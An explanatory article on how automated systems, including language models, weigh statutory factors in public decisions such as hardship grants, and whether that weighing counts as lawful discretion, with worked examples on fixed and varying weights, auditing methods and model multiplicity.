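# Automated decisions and the choice of weights: discretion, legality and accountability

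## Decision factors, weights and discretion

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to guide the officials who make them. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, applies the term to everything from computerised decision trees to machine-learning systems whose outputs their programmers may not foresee. He cites a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office in which 70 per cent of government bodies were piloting AI or planning to use it. British authorities have already used algorithms to grade visa applications, select benefit claims for investigation and support decisions in children's social care.

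Many administrative decisions depend on several factors. Suppose a council can afford one more hardship payment and two people apply for it. One has no income but is in good health, and the other has a small income but is gravely ill. The statute requires the official to consider both need and health but does not rank them. Officials have always had to rank such factors, often without writing the ranking down. Once software makes these decisions, somebody has to settle who may choose the ranking and whether it may vary between applicants.

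A decision factor is a consideration, such as need or health, that must or may count in a decision under the law or a policy. Its weight is how much it counts relative to the other factors. A list of factors without weights settles only the cases where every factor favors the same outcome. Legislatures often leave the other cases open on purpose, because they know they cannot foresee them.

The law on automating such decisions is unsettled. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, included a project on automated decision-making in the public sector in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, by SCL, a British society for technology law, explains that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and that it is unclear whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular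 statutory function. In 2026, New Zealand's justice minister asked that country's Law Commission for a similar review. New Zealand has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use such systems lawfully and consistently, according to its commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

### Rules, standards and principles

A rule attaches a definite result to definite facts, for example by refusing a grant to anyone with savings above £6,000. Under a standard, such as one that gives grants to people in serious hardship, someone must judge whether a named quality is present. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004), an introduction for law students, describes rules as bright lines and standards as fuzzy ones, and notes that the "reasonable person" test in negligence law constrains quite differently from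 a technical rule of property law.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) explains that rules bring consistency and predictability, while standards leave room for the circumstances of the particular case. Green focuses on judges, police officers, social workers and others who apply public policy to individuals face to face. They must treat everyone equally by following set rules but also respond to each person's situation, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. Algorithms appeal to governments largely because they promise consistency, but people object to them largely for their lack of flexibility.

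Lawyers do not agree on where rules end and standards begin. *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020) finds no consensus even on what the scale between them measures, and proposes the more practical question of whether the lawgiver was trying to make the law definite and so limit discretion. That question suits lists of factors rather well. A statute that names need, health and past compliance may be precise about which factors count, yet still leave a great deal of discretion because it does not specify how much each one counts. A test of vagueness alone could miss this.

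The idea that legal considerations have weight owes its usual form to the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) argued that rules apply in an all-or-nothing way. If a rule makes a will invalid without three witnesses' signatures, a will with two is invalid, and there is nothing to balance. When two rules conflict, one of them must give way or acquire an exception. Principles, by contrast, have weight and can be balanced against other considerations. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, a man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The will was formally valid, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. The law often does let people profit from wrongs, but those cases do not refute the principle, because it was outweighed in them and must still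 be weighed in later cases.

Decision factors have weight, as Dworkin's principles do. An applicant's good health counts against a grant, more or less heavily, but does not cancel the applicant's need. Dworkin added that this weighing cannot be an exact measurement, and that people will often dispute whether one principle matters more than another. A points table nevertheless gives each factor an exact weight, which may be sensible but which somebody had to choose.

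Language models face the same problem when their instructions conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes it using Dworkin's "dimension of weight". In the paper's example, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration, and the model's reply should be accurate, refer the user to experts and reduce anxiety. If accuracy ranks high, the best reply may mention diabetes or a brain tumour, but if reducing anxiety ranks first, it may be to relax and get some sleep. All three principles are desirable, but listing them does not determine the reply. Buyl and colleagues also note that a judge's way of balancing principles spreads slowly, through precedents that later courts can correct, whereas a deployed model can repeat the same balance across millions of exchanges at once.

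### What discretion means

In everyday speech, discretion means freedom to choose, but Dworkin distinguished a weak and a strong sense of the word. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol, the sergeant has weak discretion, because applying the lieutenant's standard takes judgement. If the order is to take any five soldiers, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the lieutenant has set no standard that controls the choice. Others may still criticise the sergeant for choosing stupidly or out of spite. Dworkin also called discretion weak when it means only that nobody can reverse an official's decision.

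Dworkin drew the distinction to attack the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that judges have discretion when the rules run out. Dworkin argued that principles still bind judges at that point, so their discretion is only weak. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected this conclusion and the division between rules and principles on which it rests. Hart later conceded that he had neglected the non-conclusive force of principles, but denied ever treating all legal rules as all-or-nothing. However the dispute about judges is resolved, an official who must weigh three statutory factors plainly has discretion in the weak sense, since the statute names the factors but leaves the official to balance them.

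In public law, discretion is legal authority to choose among lawful outcomes, together with duties about how to choose. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that Canadian officials do not have strong discretion. He relies on *Roncarelli v. Duplessis*, a 1959 case in which a judge of the Supreme Court of Canada denied that public officials ever hold "absolute and untrammelled" discretion. An official must stay within the power granted, avoid whim and bad faith, avoid the appearance of bias, keep an open mind and exercise the judgement that the legislature called for.

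The amount of discretion in official decisions varies widely. McCann's examples include British Columbia's moose lottery, which allocates hunting permits by chance under the province's wildlife law, with no official judging the applicants. Vancouver issues a dog licence to any owner who supplies the information and pays the fee. Deciding whether a dog is "aggressive", and so needs a muzzle, takes judgement. A fisheries minister in Newfoundland and Labrador has still more discretion, and may refuse certain licences without giving a reason. McCann sees no difficulty in automating the moose lottery or the dog licence.

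Dworkin thought it odd to speak of discretion where someone is trying to answer a hard question by the community's own moral standards. McCann disagrees, and notes that Canadian courts still speak of discretion where the facts and the law leave only one reasonable outcome. The applicant can demand a decision made in the right way, whatever its result. If that is correct, a system would not satisfy the law merely by reproducing officials' decisions perfectly.

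### Confining and structuring it

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis defined an official as having discretion whenever the effective limits on the official's power leave a choice between courses of action, including doing nothing. This definition covers much discretion that no statute openly grants. Davis thought police officers made far more discretionary decisions in individual cases than any other class of administrator, although the traditional view was that they merely enforced the law.

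Davis wanted to cut unnecessary discretion and control the rest. Confining discretion means keeping it within boundaries, as when a statute caps a hardship grant at £2,000. Structuring it means controlling how officials use it within those boundaries, for instance by publishing a policy on which factors matter most. Davis also wanted someone else to check their decisions. He never aimed to eliminate discretion, and wrote that where it has shrunk too far, somebody must act to restore it. Remington (1969), in *Review of Discretionary Justice*, draws from Davis's book the idea that every kind of governmental decision has an optimum point between the rule of law and total discretion, and that research should find that point.

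According to McCann, the book mentions computers only once. Davis observed that the answers in old-age and survivors' claims had become so settled that computers did most of the work. Those claims were close to the rule-bound end of the scale. A points table for hardship grants is harder to place on that scale. It structures discretion by controlling how officials weigh the factors, but if nobody may ever depart from it, officials have no weighing left to do.

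### Four legal limits

In judicial review, a court checks whether a decision was lawful. It typically asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision-maker acted within their legal powers, and whether a reasonable decision-maker could have reached the same result. The court does not remake the decision and seldom reweighs the factors. A tribunal conducting merits review decides the matter afresh and can substitute a different outcome.

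A public body unlawfully fetters its discretion when it applies a rigid rule where the statute calls for individual judgement. It may adopt guidelines for consistency, but it may not treat them as binding and refuse to consider a case for departing from them.

Delegation occurs when a person or body given a power by statute passes it to another. A statute must generally authorise this, though there are exceptions, such as the English doctrine that lets civil servants act in a minister's name. Taking advice is lawful as long as the holder of the power still makes the decision.

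Sales states that English law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. A statute may impose the duty, and courts will usually imply it where a decision resembles a judicial one or where fairness requires it. Anyone who must give reasons for a decision that depended on weights needs to know those weights.

### An invented hardship grant

Take an invented scheme. A statute provides that a council "may" make a hardship grant, having regard to the applicant's need, health and past compliance with the conditions of earlier grants. It gives no weights. The council scores each factor from 0 to 10, and a higher score always favours a grant, so that 10 for health means very poor health. It then adopts fixed weights, meaning weights that it sets before any case arrives and applies alike to all cases:

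total = 0.5 × need + 0.3 × health + 0.2 × past compliance

The pass mark is 6.

| | Need | Health | Past compliance | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 6.1 | Pass |
| Applicant B | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 8.5 | Pass |

Applicant B would pass under any weights that add up to 1, because a weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest component, and B's lowest score is 8. Applicant A's grant depends on which weights the council chooses. If the council moved 0.03 of the weight from need to health, making the weights 0.47, 0.33 and 0.2, A's total would drop to 5.95 and A would fail. Nothing about A would have changed, and both sets of weights fit the words of the statute equally well.

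Now suppose that software applies the original weights and rejects everyone below 6. Someone with a terminal illness who scores 4 for need, 10 for health and 4 for past compliance gets a weighted total of 5.8 and is rejected. No official has considered whether such a grave illness should have a weight above 0.3. Under the statute, the council "may" award a grant, but it has arguably replaced that discretion with a rule that it must not award one to anyone who scores below 6.

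The council could instead give a language model the three factors and tell it to balance them for each applicant. This is case-by-case weighting, in which nobody sets weights or a formula beforehand. The model might well give the terminal illness more weight. But the legislature entrusted the council with balancing the factors, and no one at the council has balanced them if officials simply issue whatever the model produces.

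McCann argues that an algorithm that imitates an official's decisions either follows deterministic instructions, which fetters the discretion, or includes some randomness, which is not discretion. This probably overstates the problem with fixed weights, since a points table with a genuine route to an exception need not fetter anything. A council that consults a model also does not necessarily delegate its decision, if an official then makes up their own mind. Without such safeguards, the council is at legal risk whichever system it buys, because fixed weights may fetter its discretion and letting the machine set the weights may delegate that discretion unlawfully.

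## Finding out how a system sets its weights

A council cannot work out its legal position until it knows how its software weighs need against health. The vendor's description may be too vague to settle this, since "individual assessment" could mean a points table, a formula whose weights shift with the applicant's scores, or a language model that reads the whole file and recommends a result.

### Three designs

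With fixed weights, the total is a simple weighted sum:

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the applicant's score on factor i, wᵢ is that factor's weight and s is the total. The points table for the hardship grant has this form, with weights of 0.5 for need, 0.3 for health and 0.2 for past compliance. Applicant A scored 8, 3 and 6 on these factors and barely passed with a total of 6.1. If the council had chosen weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, A would have got 2.4 + 0.9 + 2.4 = 5.7 and failed.

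In a varying-weight formula, the weights themselves depend on the applicant's scores:

s = Σ wᵢ(x)xᵢ

Suppose the council believes that illness is a stronger reason for a grant when the applicant is also poor. Writing N for need, H for health and C for past compliance, it could adopt this formula:

s = 0.5N + 0.2C + 0.03NH

A now gets 4.0 + 1.2 + 0.72 = 5.92 and fails. Each point of health adds 0.03N to the total, so the effective weight of health differs between applicants even though the formula stays the same.

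| | Need, health, compliance | Total with fixed weights | Total with varying weights | Effective weight of health, fixed | Effective weight of health, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 8, 3, 6 | 6.1 | 5.92 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Applicant B | 9, 8, 8 | 8.5 | 8.26 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Terminally ill applicant | 4, 10, 4 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

The terminally ill applicant does much worse under the new formula, because low need shrinks the effective weight of health. Nobody can do better under the formula than under the points table, since the formula's weight for health, 0.03N, reaches the table's 0.3 only when need (N) is 10. Councillors who liked the idea behind the formula could easily miss this.

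Under case-by-case weighting, a language model works from a description of the applicant in words. The nearest thing to a formula for this is:

result = M(case file, instructions, model version, chance)

M stands for the model. The expression contains no weights because nobody has written any. Health may in effect be decisive for one applicant and secondary for the next, and the council can find this out only by running the model.

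### When the weights matter

Weights decide a case only when the factors conflict. B passes whatever the weights are, because all of B's scores exceed the pass mark of 6. A scores 8 for need, 3 for health and 6 for compliance. If the weights add up to 1, A's total is 6 + 2 × need's weight − 3 × health's weight, so A passes only if need has at least one and a half times the weight of health. Compliance does not appear in the formula because A's score for it equals the pass mark.

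An auditor can do this calculation without knowing the council's weights, and so identify the files in which the choice of weights matters. But the guarantee for applicants like B does not hold for every formula whose weights vary. Someone who scores 6 on all three factors gets 6 from any points table whose weights add up to 1, but 5.28 from the formula above.

### What "afresh for each case" can mean

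A vendor may advertise that its system sets new weights for each case. This is true both of the varying-weight formula, which recalculates the weight for health whenever need changes, and of a language model that balances the factors without a formula. The legal difference between them is large. Councillors can read the formula, debate whether 0.03 is the right number, and adopt it before anyone applies for a grant. With the language model, they can adopt the instructions and approve the choice of model, but the balance between need and health appears only when the model processes an applicant's file.

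Williams (2022), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that human officials often settle their criteria broadly, implicitly or even unconsciously. When software follows written rules, somebody has to specify those criteria, which may give a court more to review and less reason to defer. Williams regards this as a necessary trade-off of automation.

A language model with fixed parameters and no randomness is a function from inputs to outputs, so mathematically it too is a varying-weight formula. But it contains billions of numbers, none of them labelled "health", and no councillor decided how much illness should count. Whether the responsible body adopted a way of weighing is probably what matters in law, and we cannot determine that from the mathematics alone.

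### Formulas that a system learns

Many systems learn their formula from past cases. If the council freezes the model before using it, the result is normally a varying-weight formula.

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A tree for the hardship grant might approve anyone with a need score of at least 7 and a compliance score of at least 5, and approve everyone else only if they score at least 9 for health. A would get a grant whatever A's health score. For the terminally ill applicant, health would decide the case. The weight of health therefore depends on the applicant's other scores, even though the whole tree is short enough to print on the application form.

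Neural networks are much harder to read. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network of the form f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx. This is the varying-weight formula in different notation, where θ(x) is the list of weights the network calculates for case x. If nothing restricts how θ changes between cases, the network is no easier to interpret than any other deep network, so the paper proposes training it to keep the weights nearly constant among similar cases. Such designs still need checking, because a network built to display each factor's contribution may encode spurious correlations or hidden interactions between factors (*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, 2025). A council can approve a frozen network and test it before any applicant depends on it, but it is doubtful whether approving a network that nobody can read amounts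 to choosing its weights.

How a system learned its formula also affects who chose the weights. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation. If programmers translate an existing policy into code, policymakers have already chosen the weights, though programmers may make policy where the text is vague. A system that learns to imitate officials' past decisions only has to produce similar results, so it may use weights that the officials never used. A system that learns to predict an outcome uses whatever weights predict it best, so the important human choice is which outcome to predict. One American healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, and it underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care. If the council trained its system to predict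 who would comply with the conditions of a grant, past compliance would probably get the most weight, even if no councillor thought it the most important factor.

Imitation also raises the question of which official to imitate. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree that matched the decisions about as well as the best one. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 per cent of decisions fitted none of these trees. The researchers checked a sample of those cases by hand, and all of them involved errors in the records, charges from outside the county or details from the hearing that the data did not include. With such cases set aside, simple trees accounted for at least 85 per cent of decisions for 17 of the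 21 magistrates.

The magistrates did not all follow the same decision tree. Each ruled the same way on similar cases 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed on such cases only about 55 per cent of the time. A system trained on all their decisions could therefore learn a blend of weights that no magistrate had applied. Researchers also cannot infer one magistrate's true weights from the decisions alone, because equally accurate trees often rely on different factors.

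### Sampling and updates

Language models add two sources of variation that a frozen formula lacks. One is sampling. A model builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time, normally drawing each from several plausible candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on testing models' grammar and translation, explains that at temperature zero the model always takes its highest-scoring candidate. This removes the deliberate randomness but not quite all of the variation.

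The remaining variation comes partly from the hardware, which processes many users' requests in batches, so the exact arithmetic can depend on what else is in the batch. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, recounts a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. With software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 were identical. But settings that force identical output can slow a system by about a third, and the companies that host models for customers do not guarantee such consistency. Some do not let the customer choose the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports of OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper's three runs of the same task each had a success rate close to 96 per cent. The number of valid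 answers still varied for 10 of the 43 items, so a stable overall rate can hide changes in individual results.

Borderline applicants are most at risk from this variation between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how the probabilities that models assign to candidate words shift from run to run. The shifts had a negligible effect when a probability was close to 0 or 1, and a significant effect when it was between 0.2 and 0.8. Rerunning a model that is almost certain to write "refuse" will therefore rarely help the applicant, but if "grant" and "refuse" are about equally likely, the result may depend on when the official runs the model.

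Updates are the other source of variation. A vendor that replaces the model behind its product may change how the system weighs health against need, even if the council's instructions stay the same. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested.

### Changing one factor at a time

Asking a language model what weights it used proves little, because the reasoning it displays is not a faithful trace of the computation behind its answer and can misrepresent which factors drove it (*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, 2026). An auditor can't rely on past decisions alone either, since models that use different factors can reach the same decisions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every person in the data, although gender influenced one of them and the other relied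 on variables such as income and tax history.

A more direct test is to run a realistic case, change only one factor, run the case again and record how far the result moved. If the auditor raises A's health from 3 to 4, the points table adds 0.3 to the total and the varying-weight formula adds 0.24. One comparison cannot show which design the council has bought, because 0.24 might be a fixed weight. So the auditor repeats the test from other starting points. If need is 4 instead of 8, an extra point of health still adds 0.3 in the points table but only 0.12 in the varying-weight formula.

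Many systems return only "grant" or "refuse", but an auditor can still test them by raising one factor until the result changes. With compliance at 6, the points table starts to approve applicants at a health score of about 4.3 when need is 7, about 2.7 when need is 8, and 1 when need is 9. Each extra point of need makes up for the same amount of health, about 1.7 points. Under the varying-weight formula, the result changes at health scores of about 6.2, 3.3 and 1.1. These steps are unequal, which suggests that the weights vary. Testing a decision tree takes larger changes, because a small change has no effect unless it crosses a threshold.

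With a language model, the auditor must change only the words that describe the factor. The auditor must also run each version many times, including the unchanged file, because ordinary variation between runs may otherwise look like an effect of the factor. If the model approves A in 60 runs out of 100, and in 65 out of 100 when A's health is one point worse, the gap could easily be due to chance because there are so few runs.

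The test shows only how the system responds to what is in the file. If A's health really deteriorated, A might also lose income, and both scores would change.

### Why attribution methods disagree

As a quicker answer, vendors often offer a chart showing how much each factor contributed to the decision. Such charts usually come from attribution methods, which divide a system's score among its inputs. One of the best known, SHAP, starts from a reference case and replaces its inputs with the applicant's one by one, measuring how much the score changes each time. The order can affect the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

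The choice of reference case can reverse the sign of a SHAP value. Under the varying-weight formula, SHAP gives applicant A's health a value of +0.36 points when the reference applicant scores 0 on everything. When the reference applicant scores 5 on everything, the value is −0.39, because A is healthier than the reference applicant and so has less of a claim. The effective weight of health for A is 0.24 in both cases. All three figures are correct, because they measure different things.

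Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Besides choosing a reference case, the analyst must decide what it means for a factor to be absent. One version of SHAP replaces the absent factor's value with values from the reference group, regardless of the applicant's other scores, while another uses only values that are plausible given those scores. The two versions agree only if the factors are independent of one another, and need and ill health usually are not. The survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ranking of factors). Sarpong and Commey also warn against confusing an attribution with the effect of changing a factor.

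The methods can disagree even about the factors that an applicant would most want to know about. LIME, another common method, fits a simple weighted sum to the system's results for slightly altered versions of the case. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, found that LIME ranked home ownership first while SHAP ranked it eleventh, though the two methods shared eight of their top ten factors.

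Even the way an office records age can alter an attribution chart. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) took a model trained on a standard data set about adults' incomes and, without retraining it, replaced exact ages with age bands in the input. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of the 120 people tested. But the SHAP values changed greatly while the prediction stayed the same for between 45 and 94 per cent of them, depending on the bands. The ranking of the factors hardly changed, so their rough order was more trustworthy here than their exact values. An attribution chart can help an auditor decide which factors to test, but it would be unwise to print its numbers in a decision letter as the weights the council used.

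### How much the exact weights matter

Weights may matter less to accuracy than vendors suggest. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared four ways of making a prediction from the same information: human judgement, weights fitted to data, equal weights and weights drawn at random. The random weights still had the right sign, so a better test score always counted in an applicant's favour. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect.

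| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

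Equal weights predicted better than the human judges every time, and better than the fitted weights in three of the four available comparisons. The exception was the psychiatric diagnoses, where the fitted weights were clearly better. Dawes explained the pattern by a "flat maximum", meaning that quite large changes around the best set of weights make little difference to the predictions. Fitted weights can also do badly on new cases if they come from too small a sample. Equal weighting works only if the analyst first puts the factors on comparable scales, because adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make the grades almost irrelevant.

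In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value from its size (i), eccentricity (j) and greyness (k) using the formula ij + jk + ik, so the effective weight of each feature was the sum of the other two. Fixed, equal weights reproduced those values with a correlation of 0.97. A points table can therefore come close to a varying-weight formula over a whole population, but it may still treat individuals near the pass mark differently, as it does applicant A.

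According to Dawes, people are good at knowing which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. If so, officials should choose the factors. They also have room to choose the weights when there is a flat maximum, meaning that many sets of weights predict about equally well. A council then cannot claim that accuracy required the set it chose, and has to defend its choice as policy.

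Sometimes there is no outcome to predict. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new type of bullet, and the city's policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against injury and danger to bystanders. Researchers gave the three considerations equal weight and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each. They found one that stopped people more effectively than the existing bullet and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. Dawes noted that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weighting rule would have picked one of those eight. Hardship grants are more like this case than like predicting grades, because no later event shows whether need should have counted for more than health.

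### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

The same looseness is less reassuring to the person whose result depends on it. Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that are about equally accurate overall but differ in their weights or in their decisions about individuals. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adopts the phrase "crisis of justifiability" to describe the position of a lender whose model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would have approved.

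The amount of disagreement varies widely. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify medical images. For each combination of data and design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random numbers with which part of the training began. The copies disagreed on 1.2 per cent of the images in one blood-cell task and on 50 per cent in one breast-ultrasound task, where the diagnosis for half of the images would depend on which copy a hospital installed.

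Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found a milder problem with RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. They used the records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative points tables with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The weights differed widely, but any two tables agreed on 91 per cent of prisoners, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cut-off.

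Models can also reach the same result on different grounds. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that had made the same prediction, across 20 data sets. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, the two models' three most important factors differed by at least one. In the paper's example, sex is among the top three factors for one model but not for the other, so an auditor would suspect discrimination only after examining the first model.

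In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a number that officials could see for each person, called the conflict ratio. It is the share of equally accurate models that give the minority decision, so it cannot exceed 0.5. If 30 models out of 100 would refuse an applicant, the ratio is 0.3. They argue that the ratio could help developers meet the EU AI Act's duty to report accuracy for specific persons. The ratio depends on how thoroughly the developer searches for alternative models. In their experiments, retraining models on the same data without varying the sample missed many of the conflicts.

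When a vendor delivers one of many models that would have performed equally well, someone has chosen its weights, perhaps without noticing. An engineer may have kept the version with the best test score, or the random numbers at the start of training may have settled the choice. Williams accepts that a supplier may make purely technical choices, but insists that real policy decisions about the factors belong to the public authority, which may have to take part in the design before it buys the system. Model multiplicity strengthens that argument because accuracy does not determine which of these models to use.

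Singh and Castillo suggest making the choice openly by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 tables produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person who faces the punishment. This policy applies different weights to different prisoners, but officials could publish every table and the rule for choosing between them beforehand, so it is a varying-weight formula. On test data, however, it wrongly classed 31 per cent of those who did reoffend as low risk, compared with 17 per cent for ordinary points tables built in the same way and 84 per cent for the system now in use. It would also be hard to apply to a hardship fund, because a council with money for only one more grant cannot give two applicants the benefit of the doubt.

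## Deciding whether the system exercises discretion

Once the council knows how its software weighs need against health, it has to decide whether that weighing counts as discretion. If it does, somebody has to perform the legal duties that come with it. Legal writers disagree about whether software can exercise discretion, largely because they mean different things by the word.

### McCann's argument

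McCann holds that no algorithm exercises discretion. The argument starts from Hart, who used "discretion" to mean both the authority to choose and an intellectual virtue, a kind of wisdom in choosing. On this view, a decision is made with discretion only if somebody reasons in good faith about the applicant's circumstances and forms their own opinion of the case.

Someone must also take responsibility for the result. McCann takes this idea of commitment from the American legal scholar Robert Cover, who thought that law acquires meaning only through people who accept its consequences for human beings. Software cannot feel what is at stake, or as McCann puts it, "an algorithm does not cry; an algorithm does not die." The engineers who turn a policy into code never see its effects on applicants, and the front-line staff who do see them may leave responsibility to the software, so the council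 could refuse a grant without anyone committing to the refusal.

McCann argues that an algorithm itself is never a "site of discretion", even if it imitates officials so well that nobody could tell its decisions from theirs. Deterministic instructions fetter the discretion because they settle the answer before the applicant applies. Randomness cannot be part of discretion either, because officials have a duty not to decide arbitrarily. Officials may differ from one case to the next because they refine their criteria as they think, whereas a program varies only within boundaries that somebody set beforehand.

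The discretion is in the human choices around the software:

- whether to automate the decision
- which system to use
- how engineers design it
- how staff prepare the data that goes into it
- what officials do with its output

Data preparation is easy to overlook. If a clerk had scored applicant A's health as 2 instead of 3, A would have failed under the points table.

McCann does not object to software as a tool. In a hypothetical example, an animal charity trains an algorithm to sort dog adoption applications into those to approve, reject or examine further. An employee checks what the algorithm highlighted, looks through the rest of the form for reasons to depart from the recommendation, finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann thinks this employee has exercised discretion. The answer might change if the charity made the tool compulsory, or set caseloads that staff could meet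 only by relying on it. Canadian courts have let tribunal members discuss their cases with colleagues to keep decisions consistent, but a superior may not force them to attend these discussions, and the members who heard the case must still decide it. McCann would apply the same principle to software.

### Testing the dilemma

The varying-weight formula for the hardship grant is deterministic, but unlike the points table, it responds to combinations of facts. Whether it therefore fetters discretion less depends on why fettering is wrong.

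The closely related duty to keep an open mind suggests a test that Canadian courts have used, which is whether it would be futile to make submissions to the decision-maker. Suppose an applicant writes that she is raising two orphaned grandchildren, which none of her three scores reflects. Her letter changes nothing under either formula unless an official is willing to depart from the result. A more responsive formula may produce fewer results that call for an exception, but someone must still be able to make one.

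A language model is harder to fit into the dilemma. It can read the letter, respond to the argument about the grandchildren and recommend a grant. If the model is deterministic, McCann's argument implies that this is fettering, even though nobody adopted a rule about grandchildren and the letter could affect the recommendation.

The objection is stronger if the model's output is partly random. If the model approves applicant A in 60 per cent of runs, a council that runs it once leaves A's grant partly to chance, and McCann is right that this is not discretion. But the council could run it 101 times and follow the majority, which would favour A about 98 per cent of the time. This would remove almost all the chance, yet each run would deal with A's arguments exactly as before. Whether a system is deterministic is therefore weak evidence of whether it considers the applicant's arguments.

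McCann's point about refining criteria is more persuasive. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises Alkhatib and Bernstein's contrast between front-line officials and "street-level algorithms". Officials rethink a novel case while deciding it, whereas an algorithm produces an illogical result and improves only when trained on new data. Language models have narrowed this gap, because they can respond to an unfamiliar argument without retraining. But a model with no record of earlier cases cannot build on them. If raising grandchildren is counted towards one applicant's need on Monday, an applicant on Tuesday may not benefit unless she makes the same argument. A caseworker would probably remember the first case, and might tell colleagues. McCann's complaint that algorithmic decisions do not build up a tradition of interpretation therefore still holds, unless officials record the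 model's decisions and revise its instructions.

The dilemma also seems to prove too much, because it would deny discretion to people whose decisions are predictable. Simple decision trees could account for most of the Texas magistrates' bail decisions. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) used machine learning to look for patterns in caseworkers' discretion, and found that they exercised it mostly for people who were comparatively less vulnerable and, within that group, used it to improve outcomes. It would be odd to say that the caseworkers lost their discretion when a computer found the pattern. McCann accepts that an official may have discretion even when only one outcome is reasonable, and an official who always reaches that outcome is entirely predictable. Someone who believes that human thought is a mixture of causes and chance could use the dilemma to deny discretion to everybody.

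McCann answers that software reasons quite differently from people, even when its results look the same. This may be true, but the conclusion then rests on the claim that discretion requires human commitment, rather than on the dilemma. That claim is mainly about what we should want from officials. McCann concedes that the principles behind the legal duties may only help to motivate those duties, without justifying them.

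The worry about commitment remains serious. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, compares public-sector AI to a front-line official who is often indifferent, and warns that it can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. A single model could replace ten caseworkers, some strict and some sympathetic. But Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI does not inevitably create "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility drains away. Such sinks result from decisions about how to design the organisation. If so, a lack of commitment is a reason to run the office differently, whether or not we call what the software does discretion.

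### Whoever settles the balance

Discretion can be defined functionally, without regard to what goes on inside the decision-maker. Buyl and colleagues study the people and programs that judge which of a language model's possible answers is better, so that developers can train the model on those judgements. They define discretion as the latitude to decide which answer is better when principles conflict or fail to settle the matter, and they apply this definition to both humans and algorithms.

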